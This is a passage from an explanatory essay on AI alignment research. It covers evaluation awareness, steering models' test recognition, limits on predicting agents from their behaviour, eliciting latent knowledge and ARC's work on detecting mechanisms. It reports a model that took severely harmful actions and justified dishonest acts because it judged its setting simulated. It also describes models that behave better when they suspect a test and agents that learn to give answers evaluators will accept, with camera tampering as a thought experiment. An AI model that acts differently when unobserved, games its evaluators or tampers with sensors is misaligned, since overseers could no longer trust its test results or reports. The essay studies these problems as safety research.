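Training may have contributed to this behavior. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right, much as the CoinRun agent was right to run to the end of every training level. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Those acts put nobody outside the simulation at risk.

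### Does good conduct in a test carry over?

Anthropic later recreated the exercise in a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake, so the results do not establish what these models would do to a real target.

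Good conduct is hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in the replays Järviniemi and colleagues ran. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it, and a model can recognize a test without saying so or say so without acting on it.

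One way to vary the recognition is activation steering. Researchers find a direction c in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then replace an activation a with

a + αc

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered several open models in both directions. The steering significantly changed their safety-related behaviour, such as whether they complied with harmful requests, but the effect differed between models.

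Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it detects a test. But a feature for suspicious content might also help the model notice harmful requests, so suppressing it could increase misconduct by making those requests harder to recognize.

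*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of the two models the researchers steered. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of evaluation awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a self-preservation rate of only 12.7%, but the researchers could not steer it, so they couldn't tell whether it was well behaved or hiding the bias.

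Editing the written reasoning also has little effect in many models. In an experiment with eight open-weight models and four benchmarks, researchers inserted a sentence about being evaluated a third of the way through the reasoning and let the model finish. The answers hardly changed. When the sentence came at the start, answers to political questions were noncommittal 11.3 percentage points more often. The answers may have been largely fixed before the later insertion.

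A model may still recognize a test even after mentions of it are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) trained two models to write more type hints (notes in a program about the kind of data it uses) in test-like situations. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment, and the other 65.3 points more often.

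The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model treats it as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a marker when it does so. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

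### Equal conduct under both beliefs

If a model behaves equally well whether or not it treats a situation as a test, its good conduct in those scenarios probably doesn't depend on detecting tests. This inference holds only if the experiment changes what the model recognizes by enough to matter.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. It detects 90% of ordinary tests, and steering lowers this to 70%. Its misconduct rate then rises from 1% to 3%. In 100 runs, that is a rise from about one case to three, which a researcher could easily attribute to chance. In real use, if the model never suspected a test, the rate would be 10%.

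A model's behavior can also be consistently bad. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise about as often with added signs of a simulation as with added signs of reality, so its conduct did not depend on looking good in a test. Its conduct should have differed, though, because its task was to attack a simulated company, not a real one. By contrast, whether a model answers a question honestly should not depend on whether it is being tested. Consistency training could teach a model to ignore signs of a test, but it would have to preserve the model's response to signs that someone could get hurt.

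Another approach is to make tests so realistic that a model can't tell them apart from ordinary use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Good behavior in these scenarios is harder to attribute to a model recognizing a test, but the finding covers only the scenarios they built.

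## A medical adviser whose record fits two explanations

Realistic tests add to the record of what a system does. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even a complete record from one environment is not always enough to predict what the system will do after a single change.

The example is an AI medical adviser that chooses between two treatments. Suppose an observer knows how often each treatment has worked at each level of blood pressure. The observer also knows that the adviser has learned these rates correctly and always picks the treatment it expects to work best. Then the patients start taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. The observer still can't tell which treatment the adviser will recommend.

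### Two models, one record

The example uses structural causal models, in which a fixed rule computes each variable from some of the other variables and from hidden random factors. No variable can influence itself through a loop. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant, as the switch did with the dashboard light.

The treatments are A and B. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is healthy and 0 if it isn't. A hidden factor U stands for everything else that matters about the patient, such as fitness or attitude to health, and takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability. In both models, Z is 1 when U is 1 or 4. The models differ in when a treatment works.

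| | Treatment A works if | Treatment B works if |
|---|---|---|
| First model, Z = 1 | U is 4 | U is not 2 |
| First model, Z = 0 | U is 1, 3 or 4 | U is 2 or 4 |
| Second model, Z = 1 | U is not 1 | U is 1 or 4 |
| Second model, Z = 0 | U is 3 or 4 | U is 1 or 2 |

If a patient's U is 3, then Z is 0, and in both models A works and B fails. The next table gives the results for all five kinds of patient, where 1 means the treatment works and 0 means it fails.

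| U | Usual Z | Usual Z, both models: A | Usual Z, both models: B | Z set to 1, first model: A | Z set to 1, first model: B | Z set to 1, second model: A | Z set to 1, second model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

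The two models give identical results as long as nobody interferes with blood pressure, so data from more patients would not distinguish them. Once the drug sets Z to 1, B is the better treatment in the first model (0.8 against 0.2), and A is better in the second (0.8 against 0.4). The adviser could be using either model.

The observer might look only at patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. Among them, B always works and A works half the time. Among the other patients, each treatment works a third of the time. An adviser that always recommends B therefore does as well as possible at both levels of blood pressure, and its recommendation never changes. But patients with naturally healthy blood pressure may differ in other ways from patients who need a drug to reach it. If the adviser uses the second model, it will switch to A when everyone takes the drug.

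### How far the record narrows the answer

The record gives some information about B's advantage over A when Z is set to 1. The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. B works for all of them, which adds 0.4 to its success rate, and A works for half, which adds 0.2. For the other 60%, the record contains no outcomes at Z = 1.

In the worst case for B, it fails for all of that 60% and A works for all of them, so B's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the best case for B, the reverse happens and its advantage is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this range as two lower bounds, −0.4 for B's advantage over A and −0.8 for A's advantage over B. The second model reaches the −0.4 bound exactly. Without the record, B's advantage could have been anything from −1 to 1. The record narrows that range, but it still includes positive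 and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Their first theorem generalizes this calculation. An observer can rule out an action after an intervention if and only if another action's worst case is better than its best case. If the adviser has no other information about individual patients, the observer can rule out A when

P(Z = 1 and B works) − [P(Z = 1 and A works) + P(Z = 0)] > 0

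where the first probability comes from patients who received B and the others from patients who received A. If no comparison of this kind rules an action out, at least one causal model fits the record and makes that action the best choice. A cleverer analysis of the same data therefore can't rule it out.

The condition is easier to meet if the value set by the intervention was already common in training. Suppose a proportion p of patients have healthy blood pressure, and B still works for 100% of them and A for 50%. The left side of the condition is then p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1, which is positive if p is more than two thirds. At p = 0.8, B must work for at least 80% of all patients once they take the drug, and A can work for at most 60%, so the observer can be sure that the adviser won't recommend A.

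Prediction is harder when the change is described more vaguely. If the adviser learns only that something has altered how blood pressure arises, the range is again −1 to 1, whatever the record contains. If it also learns that 90% of a new population has Z = 1, up from 40%, Bellot and colleagues can prove lower bounds for patients with Z = 1 of −0.55 for B's advantage and −1 for A's, which don't rule out either treatment. Learning the effects of treatments in several environments, including some where researchers have intervened on related variables, can narrow the range.

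### What the observer already had to assume

The observer's position in this example is unusually favourable. Bellot and colleagues assume that the adviser chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to a world model, and that the adviser is "grounded". This means its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each action in the training environment. The observer sees the results of both treatments and knows which utility the adviser maximizes. The world model is a mathematical description of the adviser's behaviour and need not be a separate part of its network.

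Relaxing these assumptions usually widens the range. If the adviser's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.1, the two lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The adviser might also maximize its own measure of health instead of the recorded one. If its measure is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded result is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the record gives no information about the next decision.

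Even without a new intervention, the record leaves some questions about the adviser's model open. Bellot and colleagues consider an adviser fair to a patient if, in its model, the patient's expected outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of the patients in one group. The record is consistent with models in which the treatment would have worked for anywhere from 0% to 100% of these patients had they belonged to the other group. An observer therefore can't tell from the record whether the adviser is fair in this sense.

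### Agents that must have learned the causes

A record that covers many environments can support a much stronger conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a rich enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing a patient's blood pressure or moving an object by 10 cm. They also allow mixtures, in which different interventions happen with given probabilities. An agent has no regret if it always does as well as possible. If this holds under all of these mixtures, then for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the agent's choices reveal the causal links among all the variables that influence the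 utility, along with their probabilities. If its regret is small but not zero, an observer can recover an approximate model. The errors in that model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

The proof looks for the points where the agent changes its action. A version of the medical example shows why those points are so informative. Suppose that a proportion q of the patients in a ward have had their blood pressure set to a healthy level. The rest belong to a reference group for whom A always works and B never does. The adviser can't tell the patients apart, so it has to choose one treatment for everyone. If g is B's advantage over A among the patients with altered blood pressure, B is the better choice when

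qg − (1 − q) > 0

In the first causal model, g is 0.6, so the adviser switches from A to B when q passes 62.5%. An observer who sees the switch between 62% and 63% can infer that g is between about 0.59 and 0.61. In the second model, g is −0.4, so the adviser recommends A at every value of q. If the observer then uses a different reference group, for whom B always works and A never does, the adviser will switch from B to A when q passes about 71%.

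Unchanged recommendations are much less informative. If the observer tries only values of q up to 50% with the first reference group, the adviser will recommend A even if B works for every patient with altered blood pressure and A works for none. The observer would therefore learn nothing about g by repeating such tests.

For the same reason, Richens and Everitt assume that the best policy changes under at least some changes to the environment. If B were the best treatment in every possible population, an adviser could always recommend B and have no regret, even if it had learned nothing about blood pressure. Their theorem therefore relies on the agent changing its action when a different one becomes better. It doesn't contradict the result of Bellot and colleagues, because good results in one environment don't show that the adviser will do well after someone sets Z to 1.

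The theorem requires the agent to do well under local interventions on every variable in the environment, even hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than a full model. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by altering the environment, which excludes most game agents and robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended part of the result to such agents in 2025.

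"Learned" here means only that the agent's choices under all these changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, so the network need not contain a part that a researcher could read as that model.

### The same switch with a different goal

In the ward example, the observer could infer g only by knowing how much the adviser values a cure in each group. Suppose the adviser switches to B at 62.5%. It may expect an advantage of 0.6 and value all patients equally, or expect an advantage of 0.3 and give patients in the reference group half as much weight.

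Richens and Everitt avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the utility is known. Their theorem therefore does not establish whether an agent has adopted the goal its designers intended, and even an agent that understands its environment very well can still exhibit goal misgeneralization.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that answer questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, introduced the problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report describes an AI model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras have been tampered with, and the problem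 is how to train it to report this.

### Honest answers and answers that satisfy the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful. But they prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. This suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

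A person or some other evaluator has to decide which answers are correct, so an agent could learn to give the answer the evaluator would accept instead of its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty to train an AI model. If the engineer always overlooks the same kind of fault, and 50 of the pieces have it, an agent that correctly identifies every fault will match only 950 of the labels, while an agent that predicts the engineer's labels can match all 1,000. More generally, one of the theorems shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward under all changes to the environment will be an evaluation simulator.

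Suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 pieces correctly. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator both get a perfect score, and they differ only on later code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The impossibility theorem covers this case. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. Such a method may produce the evaluation simulator, so it can't guarantee an honest agent.

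This conclusion is close to the assumption, since a method that is indifferent between two agents could produce either. The proof is still useful because it shows that perfect feedback does not remove the ambiguity. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and real training methods are not indifferent, because they find some policies more easily than others. That tendency might favour honesty or work against it.

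Friedl and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the questions ask only for the values of variables, that the developers and the agent use the same set of variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. Dropping the assumption of shared variables could make the problem harder, because an advanced system might describe the world in terms that don't correspond to human ones.

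*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. After training, developers ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Varying the oversight could teach the model how answers should change as oversight improves, which is more informative than training under one fixed standard. But if the training never includes an ideal evaluator, the model has to extrapolate. It could extrapolate to the truth or to the judgment of a very careful person, and these may differ on questions that no person can check.

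### Looking inside the model

The theorem covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using information from inside the model as feedback. The bounds that Bellot and colleagues prove also concern behaviour. Two advisers with identical records might have different internal calculations, and a researcher who understood those calculations could predict which treatment each would recommend.

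There is some evidence that this can work. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations represented the state of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for board positions unlike any in its training data.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work by Mallen and colleagues, who trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, often recovered the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model's output was wrong.

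However, a probe trained on human-checked answers may have the same ambiguity as the model. If "what is true" and "what a person would conclude" agree on all those answers, the probe could learn to detect either. Researchers who look inside a model therefore still need cases where the competing explanations predict different results, as they did with the two pathways in the robot policy π0.5.

### Can we always tell two mechanisms apart?

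ARC has asked whether examining a model's internals would be enough even in principle. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, it considers a model that predicts cameras will show a diamond in a vault. The model may predict this because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped to detect the tampering by noticing that a different mechanism had produced the same prediction.

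ARC's later essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to show how this could fail. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for at least some choices of a. But a Carmichael number, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, isn't prime and still passes for every a.

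Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons. A number n passes for every a when it has no repeated prime factors and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are equal. The Carmichael number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it meets the condition because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to search for a large prime with an additional property. If the property is very rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, if people search for plans that a model predicts will look good on camera, they may get one that tampers with the cameras.

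Better tests can distinguish the two kinds of number. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, when n is prime, only 1 and −1 can have a square that leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n. For 561, the test can find 67, whose square is 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which proves that 561 isn't prime. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found these better ones, and ARC knows of no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. Training might likewise produce a good predictor without producing any method for recognizing tampering.

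The medical adviser's problem is different, because the record of treatments lacks the information needed to choose between the two causal models, and no amount of computing can supply it. With a number, or a network whose weights are available, all the information is there, but extracting it might take too long. If no efficient method for recognizing tampering exists, neither rewarding a model for reporting tampering nor doing interpretability research would find one.

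ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Still, the essay gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It also considers making sensors so hard to fool that doing the intended task is easier. That could avoid the problem but would require people to keep their sensors secure against increasingly capable systems.

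Detecting a new mechanism would not show whether it was harmful. A guard might use a method that never appeared in training to protect the diamond from a new kind of thief. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar mechanism would raise a false alarm in this case, but one that ignored them could miss tampering.

ARC now aims to explain how networks produce their behaviour in training and to use those explanations to predict what the networks will do elsewhere. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, its executive director, describes two bets behind this plan. He thinks the first, that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman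 AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
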